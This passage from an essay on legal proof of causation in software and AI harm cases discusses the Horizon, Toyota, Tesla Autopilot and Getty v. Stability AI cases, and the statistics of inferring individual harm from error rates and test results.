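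Worden made a parallel argument about money. He estimated the total losses from bugs and spread them over all sub-postmasters, so that bugs accounted for no more than £25,000 of the £18.7 million the claimants sought. This repeats the mistake of treating the claimants as a random sample, but correcting it doesn't fully answer the argument. According to Dawson, Worden's method made the effect of bugs on the whole network 160 times the effect on the claimants. On those figures, bugs cost the network about £4 million. Even if the claimants had borne all of it, bugs would explain only about a fifth of their losses.

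The Post Office's argument would therefore have had some force if the £4 million had been reliable. But it depended on Fujitsu having found the bugs and recorded what they cost. In posts about the case on his blog, Shape of Code, the software researcher Derek Jones says a proper estimate would need the number of coding mistakes in the system and, for each one, the probability that a user's input will trigger it. He knows of nobody outside research projects who has obtained such data.

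Fraser gave another reason to think the total might be too low. Worden had argued that there were unlikely to be many small, undiscovered bugs, because money that disappears in one place has to turn up in another. But the Post Office kept unattributed money in a suspense account and could add it to its profits after three years. Some of that money may have corresponded to false shortfalls in the branches. Worden admitted that he had missed this point in a report he had read. Dawson calls Fraser's discussion of the suspense account a digression because it doesn't affect the mistake about random samples, but it matters a good deal to the £4 million.

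### A chatbot that fails once in a million conversations

Suppose a developer proves that its chatbot gives a certain kind of dangerous answer in only one conversation in a million. Over 100 million conversations, the chatbot will still give about 100 such answers. In *Post Office Horizon System*, Jones (2021) compares the rarity argument to saying that nobody is likely to win a lottery because each ticket has only a 1 in 14 million chance. Someone usually wins because so many people play.

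The harmed user still has to rule out other causes, and a low failure rate can legitimately help the developer on this point. Suppose the chatbot sometimes misreads a child's weight in pounds as kilograms and so recommends 2.2 times the correct dose of a medicine. Of the 100 parents who get this answer, 40 follow it. Another 10,000 parents who use the chatbot accidentally give a child too much medicine for unrelated reasons. If the court knows only that a parent used the chatbot and gave an overdose, the chance that this mistake was responsible is 40 in 10,040, or about 0.4%.

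Now suppose the child received exactly 2.2 times the correct dose, and only ten of the other 10,000 parents made an error of that size. The chance that the chatbot's mistake was responsible rises to 40 in 50, or 80%, although the failure rate is still one in a million. The chance is higher because the harm matches a known fault and few other causes produce the same pattern.

A developer's fault records can therefore be more useful than the system's overall error rate, because they can show what to look for in an individual case. They can also show whether the error rate is believable. If the developer counted only the failures that users reported, the true rate could be far higher, as it was with the Dalmellington bug.

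### What the error records proved

Fujitsu kept a file on each problem that reached its engineers, as well as notes on known errors. Coyne and his assistants examined about 7,500 of these records, almost ten times as many as Worden did. Fraser preferred Coyne's evidence, partly for this reason and partly because Worden had taken the Post Office's side on disputed facts.

In September 2005, for example, the Callendar Square bug affected the branch of that name in Falkirk. Transactions that staff entered didn't appear on the system, so they entered them again. Horizon also doubled some transfers of money within the branch. The accounts came out £6,414.46 short. Horizon's support centre agreed that there had been a fault in the system, but another team refused to set aside the part of the shortfall that came from the transfers.

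In January 2019, the Post Office's solicitors told the claimants that this bug was known to have affected only that one branch. But in February 2006 Anne Chambers, who worked at Fujitsu, had written in an email that the problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". A spreadsheet she compiled from 2004 and 2005 error records listed 30 branches, 19 of which had mismatches in their accounts. In her notes, she described the 30 as the majority of the cases that had reached the engineers, so even this list was incomplete.

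Worden's method gives a bug that occurred 19 times about a two in a million chance of affecting a given claimant's branch in a given month. He could have applied the same calculation to any of the 19 sub-postmasters with mismatched accounts, and it would have led to the wrong conclusion each time.

Fraser found the records persuasive because Fujitsu's staff wrote them at the time, for each other, not to defend Horizon in court. In some, staff noted that visiting engineers or the Post Office's own auditors had seen a problem occur and had ruled out a mistake by the user. But Fraser also thought that Fujitsu regularly used "user error" as a catch-all explanation, which would make a count of confirmed bugs too low. A record in which an engineer admitted a fault is therefore stronger evidence than one in which an engineer blamed the user.

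These records mainly showed that Horizon could produce false shortfalls, which is the equivalent of general causation. Fraser wrote that to decide an individual claim, a court should look at the branch's activity in the relevant period, weigh the evidence that a particular bug existed, and then decide the likely cause of the discrepancy. The bug's rarity across millions of other accounts would not be enough to decide the claim.

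Error records can help with this second step too, because a bug may leave traces. In 2010 Gareth Jenkins of Fujitsu examined whether the Callendar Square bug could explain losses at a branch in West Byfleet. He reported that the branch's system events from mid-2005 to the end of 2009 showed no sign of the bug, that the branch had made no calls about the usual symptom, and that Fujitsu had fixed the bug in March 2006. This is the right kind of inquiry, but its reliability depends on how much the investigator knows about the bug. Fraser later found that the bug's effects had continued until 2010.

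No court carried out that inquiry for the claimants in *Bates*. Fraser expressly made no findings about individual losses, so the judgment leaves open how much of the £18.7 million was due to bugs. The parties settled for £58 million before the trials that would have examined those losses. According to Marshall, in *Written evidence from PAUL MARSHALL, barrister, of Cornerstone Barristers (PPS0024)*, the claimants spent about £46 million to recover £11.5 million in compensation. Parliament has since quashed many Horizon convictions by statute, as *Misunderstanding Digital Computer Technology in Court* (2024) notes. Sub-postmasters' compensation claims have gone to special schemes, which Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, criticises as slow and adversarial.

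## Toyota and Tesla crashes: inference by elimination and inference from vehicle data

Fujitsu's engineers wrote down many of the faults they found in Horizon, but Toyota's engine computers kept no record of their own software failures. So when drivers said their cars had sped up by themselves, their lawyers tried to prove a software fault by ruling out the other explanations. In a later case about a fatal Tesla crash, the car had recorded a great deal about the minute before the crash, but the two sides still disagreed about the cause.

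### Two crashes with no record of a fault

In September 2007 Jean Bookout, 76, was leaving an Oklahoma highway in a 2005 Toyota Camry when she found she couldn't stop. According to Safety Research & Strategies' *Toyota Electronics = Guilty In Bookout*, she pulled the parking brake, which left a 100-foot skid mark from one rear tyre and a 50-foot skid mark from the other. The car still crossed the road at the bottom of the ramp and ran into an embankment. Her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died.

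Toyota had recalled many cars over loose floor mats and sticky accelerator pedals, but not Bookout's. Claims Journal (2013) reported during the trial that Toyota had won both injury cases that had reached a jury verdict since the recalls. The Bookout jury found that electronic defects had caused the crash and awarded $3 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case* (2013). Toyota settled before the jury could add punitive damages.

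In April 2009, Ida Starr St. John, also driving a 2005 Camry, was at a stop sign outside a school in Georgia. She testified that the car took off when she lifted her foot from the brake and kept accelerating while she tried to stop it. It hit a sign, a tree and a brick column at the gymnasium entrance.

In both cases the main rival explanation was that the driver had pressed the accelerator by mistake. Engineers call this pedal misapplication.

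### What the software experts could show

In older cars a cable connects the accelerator to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. In these Camrys a computer read the pedal's position and opened the throttle electronically. Michael Barr, a software expert who testified for Bookout and was also hired by St. John's estate, examined the program that did this. In the St. John case, federal judge Selna had to decide how much of Barr's evidence a jury could hear (*In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices*, 2013).

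According to Barr, the program consisted of tasks that ran side by side. A bug or a hardware error could corrupt the computer's memory, which could stop a task. Barr called this task death. Most tasks could die without the car detecting it. One large task, "Task X", both set the throttle and ran safety checks, so its death could cause a problem and also disable some of the protection against it. The remaining fail-safe worked only if the driver took all pressure off the brake pedal for about a fifth of a second, which a frightened driver might not do.

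This evidence showed general causation, meaning that the software could fail dangerously. But when Task X stops running, the throttle freezes in its current position, and St. John's car was standing still with its engine idling. A throttle frozen at idle would not make a car take off, so Selna barred Barr from blaming Task X specifically. A frozen throttle could explain Bookout's crash better, because her car was already moving fast.

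Another of the estate's experts, Carl Muckenhirn, had found a bug that did fit, which in certain circumstances would open the throttle from idle to an angle of 84 degrees. But the experts had found it too late to test it, and Selna excluded it because it was testable and they hadn't tested it. He didn't hold the lack of testing against the rest of their theory, because he thought it unfair to demand a test that nobody could carry out. According to one expert, there were more than 16 million possible combinations of dead tasks, and the outcome of each also depended on what the car was doing at the time.

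With that bug excluded, no expert could say which fault had caused the crash. Selna therefore let the experts describe what might have happened, but did not let them tell the jury that software had caused this crash or that St. John had been pressing the brake. The Oklahoma court gave Barr more freedom. According to *Embedded Expert* (2013), he told Bookout's jury that a software malfunction had caused the crash and that the driver had not pressed the wrong pedal.

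### The malfunction doctrine

Toyota asked Selna to dismiss the St. John case because the estate could not name the defect. He refused, and ruled that a jury could decide the claims that Toyota had designed the car defectively and failed to warn its owners. He relied on Georgia's version of the malfunction doctrine. Section 3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of American law, allows a court to infer a defect without identifying it on two conditions:

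1. The incident was of a kind that ordinarily happens because of a product defect.
2. In this particular case, it was not solely the result of causes other than a defect that existed when the product was sold.

One of the Restatement's illustrations concerns a car that has been driven 300 miles. The driver feels something crack near the steering column, the wheel spins and the car hits a wall. An expert lists four defects that could be responsible but can't say which one was. The driver can still win without the court choosing between them, because the manufacturer is liable whichever it was. If each defect has a 20% probability of being the cause, the probability that one of the four caused the crash is 80%, even though no single defect is more likely than not to have caused it.

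Georgia's courts also had a practical reason for allowing such proof. In one tyre case, the blowout had destroyed the part that might have contained the defect. The court said that if the plaintiff lost for that reason, manufacturers would escape liability whenever a defect destroyed its own evidence. Selna extended this reasoning to software that leaves no trace.

The doctrine could matter a great deal for machine-learning systems, since nobody may ever be able to identify the fault in one. But the first condition will often be hard to meet. Steering columns in new cars don't normally crack unless something is wrong with them. Even a carefully designed chatbot sometimes gives a wrong answer, so the fact that it recommended a dangerous dose once doesn't show that its design was defective.

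### How good is the list of alternatives?

An inference by elimination depends on whether the list of other causes is complete and on how strongly the evidence counts against each of them. Suppose investigators collect 1,000 crashes in which a driver reported sudden acceleration, and ask how many would have left evidence like that in the plaintiff's case. The figures are invented:

| Cause | Crashes | Share with evidence like the plaintiff's | Crashes that remain |
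|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pedal | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| Floor mat or sticky pedal | 80 | 5% | 4 |
| Software fault | 20 | 75% | 15 |

Software caused 15 of the 28 remaining crashes, or 54%, although it caused only 2% of the original thousand. If 3% of the wrong-pedal crashes left such evidence, 27 of them would remain instead of nine, and the probability of a software fault would fall to 33%. The probability also falls if the list of possible causes leaves one out. If worn parts caused another ten crashes and half of them left the same evidence, software would account for 15 of 33, or 45%.

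The plaintiff needs evidence that would be rare if the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. A sincere denial is not rare, because people who press the accelerator by mistake usually believe they are braking. Bookout's lawyers relied heavily on the skid marks, which one lawyer said "showed that she was braking" (Safety Research & Strategies, 2013). The marks came from the parking brake, so they show that she was trying to stop but not which pedal her foot was on. At 45 miles an hour a car covers 100 feet in about a second and a half, and a driver could easily keep a foot on the wrong pedal for that long.

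The estate in the St. John case had a little more evidence of this kind. A witness saw her steer around a parked car, and another saw tyre marks that had not been there earlier in the day. The car's event data recorder, which stores a few measurements around a crash, recorded a speed of between 44 and 48 miles an hour at impact. The estate's reconstruction expert calculated that the car could have reached 51. The gap might mean that she was braking, or only that the throttle was not fully open.

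Toyota's evidence had a similar weakness. One of its experts, an occupational therapist who specialised in older drivers, identified factors that raised St. John's risk of a crash, but did not say that all of them had played a part in this one. This evidence about a class of drivers can't show what St. John's foot did.

Selna thought that if the jury believed St. John, it would eliminate "the one competing cause". This seems too quick. Georgia courts had rejected claims over failed brakes and airbags because the plaintiffs had not excluded causes such as poor repairs. Selna distinguished those cases because everyone in them agreed that a part had failed, whereas here the parties disputed whether anything had failed. But a jury that decided the car had malfunctioned would still have to decide why. The Camry was about four years old, and the estate's own experts gave evidence about corrosion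 in its throttle. A fault that develops with age might not come from a defect present when the car was sold.

### Does the inference turn ignorance into proof?

Manufacturers object that the doctrine rewards plaintiffs for not knowing what happened. A federal court in Georgia made this point well in *Justice v. Ford* (2012), a case about a fire in a parked car. The court noted that the plaintiffs' own expert would not say a defect had probably caused the fire, yet the plaintiffs wanted jurors with no technical knowledge to reach that conclusion from the same evidence.

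A case against Ford shows how broadly courts can apply the inference. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) describes a Mustang that exploded in Florida in 2017 and severely burned its owner, Robert Hetsler. Experts never found the cause. Hetsler first said he had been asleep in the parked car with the engine idling, and later that he had been driving. Another company had fitted a supercharger, and at one point Ford's lawyers suggested that Hetsler had been smoking. The jury could still presume a defect under Florida's "Cassisi inference", which applies when a product malfunctions in normal use, and it awarded $103 million. Ford complained that courts were applying the inference too broadly, according to Claims Journal, which carried the same article. An appeals court upheld the award in July 2026, but mainly because it found Ford's arguments inadequate and misleading, so the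 ruling is weak evidence that the inference was sound.

The objection is persuasive when the plaintiff can show only that the crash is unexplained. It is less persuasive when the evidence makes the other explanations unlikely, because the 54% in the table then comes from what investigators know about pedals and mats rather than from their ignorance about the software.

Toyota's argument also relied on missing evidence. One of the estate's experts, Nigel Jones, accused the company of treating the absence of proof of a software failure as proof that there had been none. Selna answered that an absence of recorded failures would have supported Toyota if the software had tracked them, but the software did not, so the absence was inconclusive. The table's figures support this reasoning. If the car had logged 90% of its software failures, only 1.5 of the 15 software crashes would be expected to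 leave an empty log, and such a log would lower the probability of a software cause from 54% to about 10%. If the car logged none of them, an empty log would be equally likely whatever the cause, and the probability would stay at 54%.

### What the Tesla recorded

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured. Her family and Angulo sued Tesla.

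Much of the evidence that the Toyota plaintiffs lacked was available here. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the two sides agreed on these facts:

- Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour on this road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and raised the speed to 62.
- About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake while he did so.
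- The car detected the stop sign, the line on the road, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It gave no audible warning of them and did not apply its emergency brakes.
- Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact and displayed an alert. The car gave no reason for the shutdown.
- In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", Autopilot's penalty for inattentive driving. He often cleared them by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. He had received one on this trip.

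Nobody disputed that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, so these facts settle a question like the one that divided the parties in the Toyota cases. In a more recent crash, a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. A similar finding would probably have ended St. John's case.

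But a recording is only as reliable as the equipment that makes it. In the Camry, the signals from both accelerator sensors passed through the same chip. If the chip failed, the two signals would agree even if both were wrong. A log made from those signals could show a driver pressing the accelerator when the driver was not touching it.

The Tesla data also didn't settle whether pressing the accelerator had switched off automatic emergency braking, which the parties disputed. The data showed that the car didn't brake, but not whether it had malfunctioned or worked as designed.

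Tesla and the plaintiffs explained the same events differently. In a statement to NPR (2025), Tesla said the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" and blamed a distracted driver who was speeding and overriding the system. The plaintiffs stressed that the car had detected a pedestrian and a parked vehicle and driven into them without sounding a warning.

### Why crash statistics did not decide the case

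The plaintiffs also relied on findings about Tesla crashes in general. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator, had concluded that Autopilot's warnings did not keep drivers attentive enough. It found crashes with late or no evasive action across all versions of the hardware. After Tesla voluntarily recalled the cars, NHTSA counted another 20 crashes.

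This evidence helps show that the danger was real and, where it predates the crash, that Tesla should have known about it. But a collection of crashes doesn't give a crash rate, because it leaves out the journeys that ended safely. It also doesn't show how many of the same drivers would have crashed without Autopilot.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had used statistics to argue the opposite, claiming that about half a million people would have been saved if every car had had Autopilot. The plaintiffs cited this claim as one of the statements Tesla had used to promote the system. According to Ars Technica's *Experts lay into Tesla safety in federal autopilot trial*, a Tesla engineer testified that the company had not kept good track of Autopilot crashes before 2018. Comparisons are also difficult because the manual told drivers to use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on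 highways and similar roads without junctions, and a low crash rate on those roads is weak evidence of how safe the system was on Card Sound Road at night.

Even an accurate figure in Tesla's favour could not have ruled out Autopilot as a cause of this crash, because a system that reduces crashes overall can still cause particular ones, just as the chatbot prevented some overdoses and caused others.

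Tesla's best statistical point, which the plaintiffs' experts accepted, was that people reach for their phones in all kinds of cars and that drivers without Autopilot also run the stop sign at this junction. The court needed to know how much more often people look away when Autopilot is on, and the parties disagreed about that. If people look away three times as often, two-thirds of their glances with Autopilot on would be in excess of the normal number. But McGee was not an average user. His 23 strikeouts might mean that Autopilot had made him complacent, or that he would have been looking at his phone in any car.

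Toyota's complaint figures were used in a similar way. A search of its database for unintended acceleration complaints returned about 60,000 results, although most probably concerned a different problem, according to an internal email. Selna accepted the email as evidence that Toyota had notice of a possible danger, not as proof that the complaints were true.

### Would a different design have prevented the crash?

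The data established most of what the car and driver did, but the plaintiffs still had to show that the crash would not have happened with a better design. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the three design changes the plaintiffs proposed, each of which requires a different kind of judgement.

Automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane is the easiest to assess, because it is largely a matter of physics. At 62 miles an hour the car covered about 91 feet a second, so it was roughly 150 feet from the Tahoe when Autopilot shut off. If it had immediately braked as hard as a car typically can on a dry road, it would have hit the Tahoe at about 16 miles an hour. If it had started braking that hard two seconds earlier, it would have stopped in time. Engineers could run the recorded sensor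 data through a different braking program to see when that program would have braked. But such a program might also brake for harmless objects and cause other collisions, as the Chamber argues. A recording of one crash can't show how often that would happen, so fleet data would help in assessing whether the alternative was safer overall.

Tesla could also have used geofencing to stop Autopilot from working on this type of road, and McGee would then have had to steer. The plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings thought he had reached for the phone because he believed the car would handle the driving. McGee's evidence partly supports this. He had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, although he knew it would not stop for signs. But Cummings admitted that it would be "speculative" to say he would not have been using his phone if Autopilot had been unavailable.

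The third proposal was a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. A camera could have detected McGee looking down, but its effect would depend on how quickly it warned him and whether he responded. The earlier strikeouts are evidence of how he reacted to warnings. They suggest that another chime might have achieved little, but that a system he could not reset by parking might have kept Autopilot off for the rest of the trip. We can again only guess what he would then have done with his phone.

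The Chamber objects that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. That is relevant to whether Tesla's design was unreasonable, but it doesn't settle causation, because a safety feature that no manufacturer had yet adopted could still have saved Benavides Leon. The fact that McGee could have avoided the crash by looking up doesn't settle causation either, since his inattention and the car's design could both be but-for causes.

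In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and 67% on McGee, according to Fintool. These percentages depend on how the jury judged each party's conduct, so they are not probabilities of causation and could not be calculated from the vehicle data. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

Reuters' *US judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026) reported that Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it. According to Electrek, she had also sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" conduct in the case. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the case as pending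 there in August 2026. The Chamber wants the whole verdict overturned. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) opposes the punitive damages, partly because the jury held McGee primarily responsible.

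## Getty Images v. Stability AI: do test results show what real users received?

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Much of Getty's evidence came from tests that its own side had run for the lawsuit, whereas the Tesla plaintiffs had a recording of the crash itself.

Stable Diffusion turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. Its training data included watermarked pictures from Getty's websites. The watermarks show the name Getty Images or iStock, another of the company's brands. The model sometimes added imitations of these watermarks to the pictures it generated, and Getty argued that this infringed its trade marks.

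In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), in the High Court of England and Wales, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith had to decide whether British users had ever received pictures with the watermarks before she could decide whether the marks were infringing. Both sides accepted that Getty had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that each version of the model had produced at least one picture with each watermark in the UK. Stability didn't argue that a handful of pictures would be too few to matter.

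Proving that at least one picture had a watermark is far easier than proving, as an injured person must, that the system harmed them in particular. Suppose a version of the model puts a watermark on one picture in a million, and people in the UK make five million pictures with it. The expected number of watermarks is five, and the chance that there are none is 0.7%. But if a particular user made 200 pictures, the chance that any of them had a watermark is 0.02%.

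### Prompts written to produce a watermark

Getty had no figure for how often users got its watermarks. Its expert, Professor Farid, worked with its solicitors to enter four kinds of prompt into seven versions of the model:

- captions copied from Getty's websites, including one of 63 words about Barack Obama and François Hollande reviewing troops at the White House
- the same captions after ChatGPT had reworded them
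- new prompts in the style of Getty's captions, such as one about "Fred Smith of Brittingham Hotspur" celebrating a win over Arsenal
- short prompts containing the words "news photo" or "vector art"

The five older versions, from 1.2 to 2.1, all produced watermarks. The two newest, XL and 1.6, produced none in 2,600 attempts, but in experiments for another part of the case, XL produced one and 1.6 produced three.

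Ms Varty, who chose or wrote many of the prompts, testified that she was interested only in getting watermarks. If a prompt produced ugly or ridiculous pictures but also watermarks, she would have kept using it. Stability's expert, Professor Brox, called the tests a valid "proof of existence", meaning they showed that some prompts produce watermarks. Farid agreed that the tests couldn't show how likely a user was to get one. Both experts thought Getty's prompts probably made watermarks look more common than they were.

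The rate among users depends on two things, and Getty's tests addressed only one of them. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains the words "vector art", and half the pictures made from such prompts have a watermark:

watermarks per picture = share of prompts of this kind × chance of a watermark with such a prompt = 1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1/2,000

If nobody outside the lawsuit pastes in a 63-word caption, such captions don't affect how often real users get watermarks, even if they produce one every time.

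Getty tried to show that people paste captions into their prompts. It searched 470,000 prompts that customers had given its own image generator and found 690 that matched at least five words of a Getty caption, or about 15 in 10,000. But a random sample of 10,000 prompts from Stable Diffusion users contained only one match, "a flower in the middle of the desert", which someone might write without copying a caption. Getty's witness accepted that the two groups of users behaved differently.

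The longer matches support that conclusion. About eight in 10,000 of the prompts to Getty's generator matched ten words or more. If Stable Diffusion users' prompts had matched at the same rate, the chance of finding no such match in the sample would have been about one in 3,000. The judge set aside the prompts that copied captions, reworded them or imitated Getty's style, because she had no evidence that real users wrote prompts like these.

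The judge accepted that real users had written the short prompts. Some had asked for "vector art", and one had told Getty about a prompt that produced an iStock watermark on well over half of its pictures. The evidence for "news photo" was thinner. It was mainly one user's picture of Donald Trump behind bars, made with version 1.5, a version that was not part of the case. But people who want a realistic picture could easily think of those words, so her inference that some British users had written them seems reasonable.

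### What users had found for themselves

Getty had also collected 26 watermarked pictures from outside its tests, some of them made from ordinary prompts. Version 2.1 put a Getty watermark on a "photo of two girls hugging", and another user of that version complained that half the pictures of a Japanese temple garden had something like Getty's stamp on them. Nobody had chosen these prompts to get a watermark, so they are much better evidence of normal use than Ms Varty's. But like the collection of Tesla crashes, Getty's collection can't show how often the problem occurred, because it leaves out the pictures without a watermark.

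The record did not show which version had made most of the 26 pictures. The judge rejected one because the person who sent it in had named three image generators, any of which could have made it. Another, of a steampunk musician, seemed to be evidence against XL but was made by a model that the public never used. It was dated more than a month before XL's first public release and came from an internal chat in which Stability's staff discussed removing watermarked pictures from the training data.

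None of the pictures was known to come from the UK. The judge thought this didn't matter, because nobody had suggested that the model works differently in different countries. That seems right, at least for people writing similar prompts in the same language.

Her findings were as follows:

| Version | Getty watermark reached a UK user | iStock watermark reached a UK user |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 | Proved | Proved |
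| 2.0 and 2.1 | Proved | Not proved |
| XL and 1.6 | Not proved | Not proved |

Stability conceded that watermarks were "non-trivial" in version 1 and that some users of 2.1 had got them without trying, which helped Getty's case on the older versions. Stability was responsible for version 1 only when people used it through the company's own services. Stability said these services produced less than 5.5% of all Stable Diffusion pictures, and that British users made only a fraction of those. The judge replied that even a small fraction was likely to be a very considerable number of pictures, which is the reasoning behind the "at least one" calculation.

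For XL and 1.6, the judge relied on the absence of complaints about watermarks. Users had complained on Reddit about the older versions, but Getty's staff and lawyers searched Reddit, Twitter and Discord and found no complaints about the newer ones. Getty argued that people throw away pictures with watermarks instead of complaining. The judge agreed that they usually do, but some users of the older versions had complained, so the lack of later complaints is fairly good evidence that watermarks had become much rarer.

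The lack of complaints is weaker evidence that there were no watermarks at all. Both experts said that no filter removes every watermarked picture from the training data, and with millions of users, one watermark in several million pictures might never lead to a complaint. The judge could reasonably hold that Getty had failed to prove its case on these versions. But she also inferred that the filter had been good enough to rule out watermarks in ordinary use, which the evidence doesn't support.

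The judge then found some trade mark infringement by the older versions. In December 2025, in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court of England and Wales, 2025), she refused Stability permission to appeal against her findings about UK users. She allowed Getty to appeal on a separate copyright question, whether the model itself can be an "infringing copy". Getty took that question to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

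### What a test with no failures proves

Stability also ran tests, using 1,000 prompts chosen at random from a public collection of real users' prompts. It made 4,000 pictures with each of four versions of its model, and none had a watermark. Yet two of those versions, 1.4 and 2.1, had certainly produced watermarks for real users.

To see how this can happen, suppose a system fails in a proportion *p* of cases and someone tests it *n* times. If the trials are independent:

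chance of no failures = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can't comfortably rule out a rate of 1%. More generally, by what statisticians call the rule of three, the upper limit on the true rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If a chatbot with a million users passes 300 trials and each user has one conversation, up to about 10,000 users could still get a dangerous answer. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

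The limit for Stability's 4,000 pictures is 3/4,000, or about one in 1,300. By October 2022, users of DreamStudio, Stability's own website, had made about 170 million pictures. At that rate, about 130,000 of them would have had a watermark.

Even this limit is too low, because the 4,000 pictures came from only 1,000 prompts. If a watermark depends mostly on the prompt, making four pictures from each adds little information, and the test is closer to 1,000 trials, with a limit of one in 333. Both experts also thought the collection contained too many prompts written by artists, so the test probably understated the problem. The judge gave the test very little weight.

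The rule of three also applies to the sample of 10,000 prompts that hurt Getty's case. The sample contained no copied caption of ten words or more, which is consistent with a rate of up to three in 10,000, or 30,000 in every 100 million prompts. It shows that Stable Diffusion's users rarely paste in captions, but it can't show that none ever has.

### Looking at what users actually received

Stability held better evidence in the 243 million pictures that DreamStudio users had made. Its lawyers said copying them would take 472 hours and storing them would be incredibly expensive, and in June 2024 Getty dropped its request for them. Getty later said it would have acted differently if Stability had denied the watermarks outright, but the judge had no sympathy. Getty could have examined the pictures, or at least a sample, and had decided not to, apparently because of the cost.

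A random sample would have been enough. If copying time is proportional to the number of pictures, copying 1% of them would have taken about five hours. If none of those 2.4 million pictures had a watermark, the upper limit on the watermark rate would have been little more than one in a million. If even one did, Getty would have had an example from a real user and would not have needed to argue about whether anyone writes prompts like Ms Varty's.

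In the United States, The New York Times and other news publishers suing OpenAI have pressed much harder for such records. Law360 reports their claim that ChatGPT sometimes produces verbatim or near-verbatim summaries of copyrighted works. The Times supported its complaint with examples of copied articles. OpenAI replied in a 2024 court filing that the newspaper had used deceptive prompts and needed tens of thousands of attempts to get them. Like Getty's tests, the examples prove that the model can produce copies, but they don't show how often it does so for ordinary users.

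In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that they were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI had offered to search for conversations that involved the plaintiffs and hand over only those, but Wang rejected this. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

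A search for a newspaper's name would miss a copied article if neither the user nor ChatGPT had mentioned its source. The full sample includes such articles, as well as the conversations that count in OpenAI's favour. If experts found 200 copied articles in the 20 million conversations, the rate would be one in 100,000. Because nobody chose the conversations for their content, that would be a fair estimate for the conversations from which OpenAI drew the sample. Wang called 20 million a small number beside the "tens of billions" of logs that OpenAI stores, according to Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. At the same rate, 20 billion similar conversations would contain about 200,000 copied articles.

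Such a rate doesn't necessarily hold for all users. The sample leaves out business customers and people who reach the model through other companies' software, who may use it differently. It also covers two years in which OpenAI changed its product. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to block copied books and articles. If copying happened in one conversation in 10,000 before a filter and one in a million after it, an average over both periods would be wrong for each.

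### When a test rate applies to one event

In the chatbot example, the company's 2% failure rate is useful evidence of how likely the poisoned user was to get a dangerous answer only if the test resembled the user's conversation in the ways that affect the chatbot's answer.

The tested system must be the same as the one the user had. It needs the same version of the model, the same system prompt (standing instructions that a company puts before every conversation) and the same settings, such as how much randomness goes into the choice of words. If the company tested the chatbot with an instruction never to name a dose, but the user reached it through a pharmacy's app that left the instruction out, the 2% figure describes a different product. XL raised a similar problem, because a picture from before its release was weak evidence of what the released version produced.

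The test questions also have to resemble the user's question, including its length, its spelling and what came earlier in the conversation. Getty's captions did not resemble users' prompts. A company's own test questions can err in the opposite direction if its staff write shorter, clearer questions than its customers do.

Repeating each question matters because these systems can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose testers ask 300 different questions once each and get three dangerous answers. Every question might have a 1% chance of a dangerous answer, or three questions might always produce one and the other 297 might never do so. The overall rate is 1% either way, but in the second case, someone who asked one of those three questions was certain to get a dangerous answer. Testers could easily distinguish the two cases by asking each question 20 times.

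The number of trials limits how rare a failure the test can detect, as the rule of three shows. Even a test that meets all of these conditions estimates only how likely a dangerous answer was before the user asked, so the philosophers' objections to bare rates still apply. Rerunning the user's own recorded conversation reproduces the event much more closely.

### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

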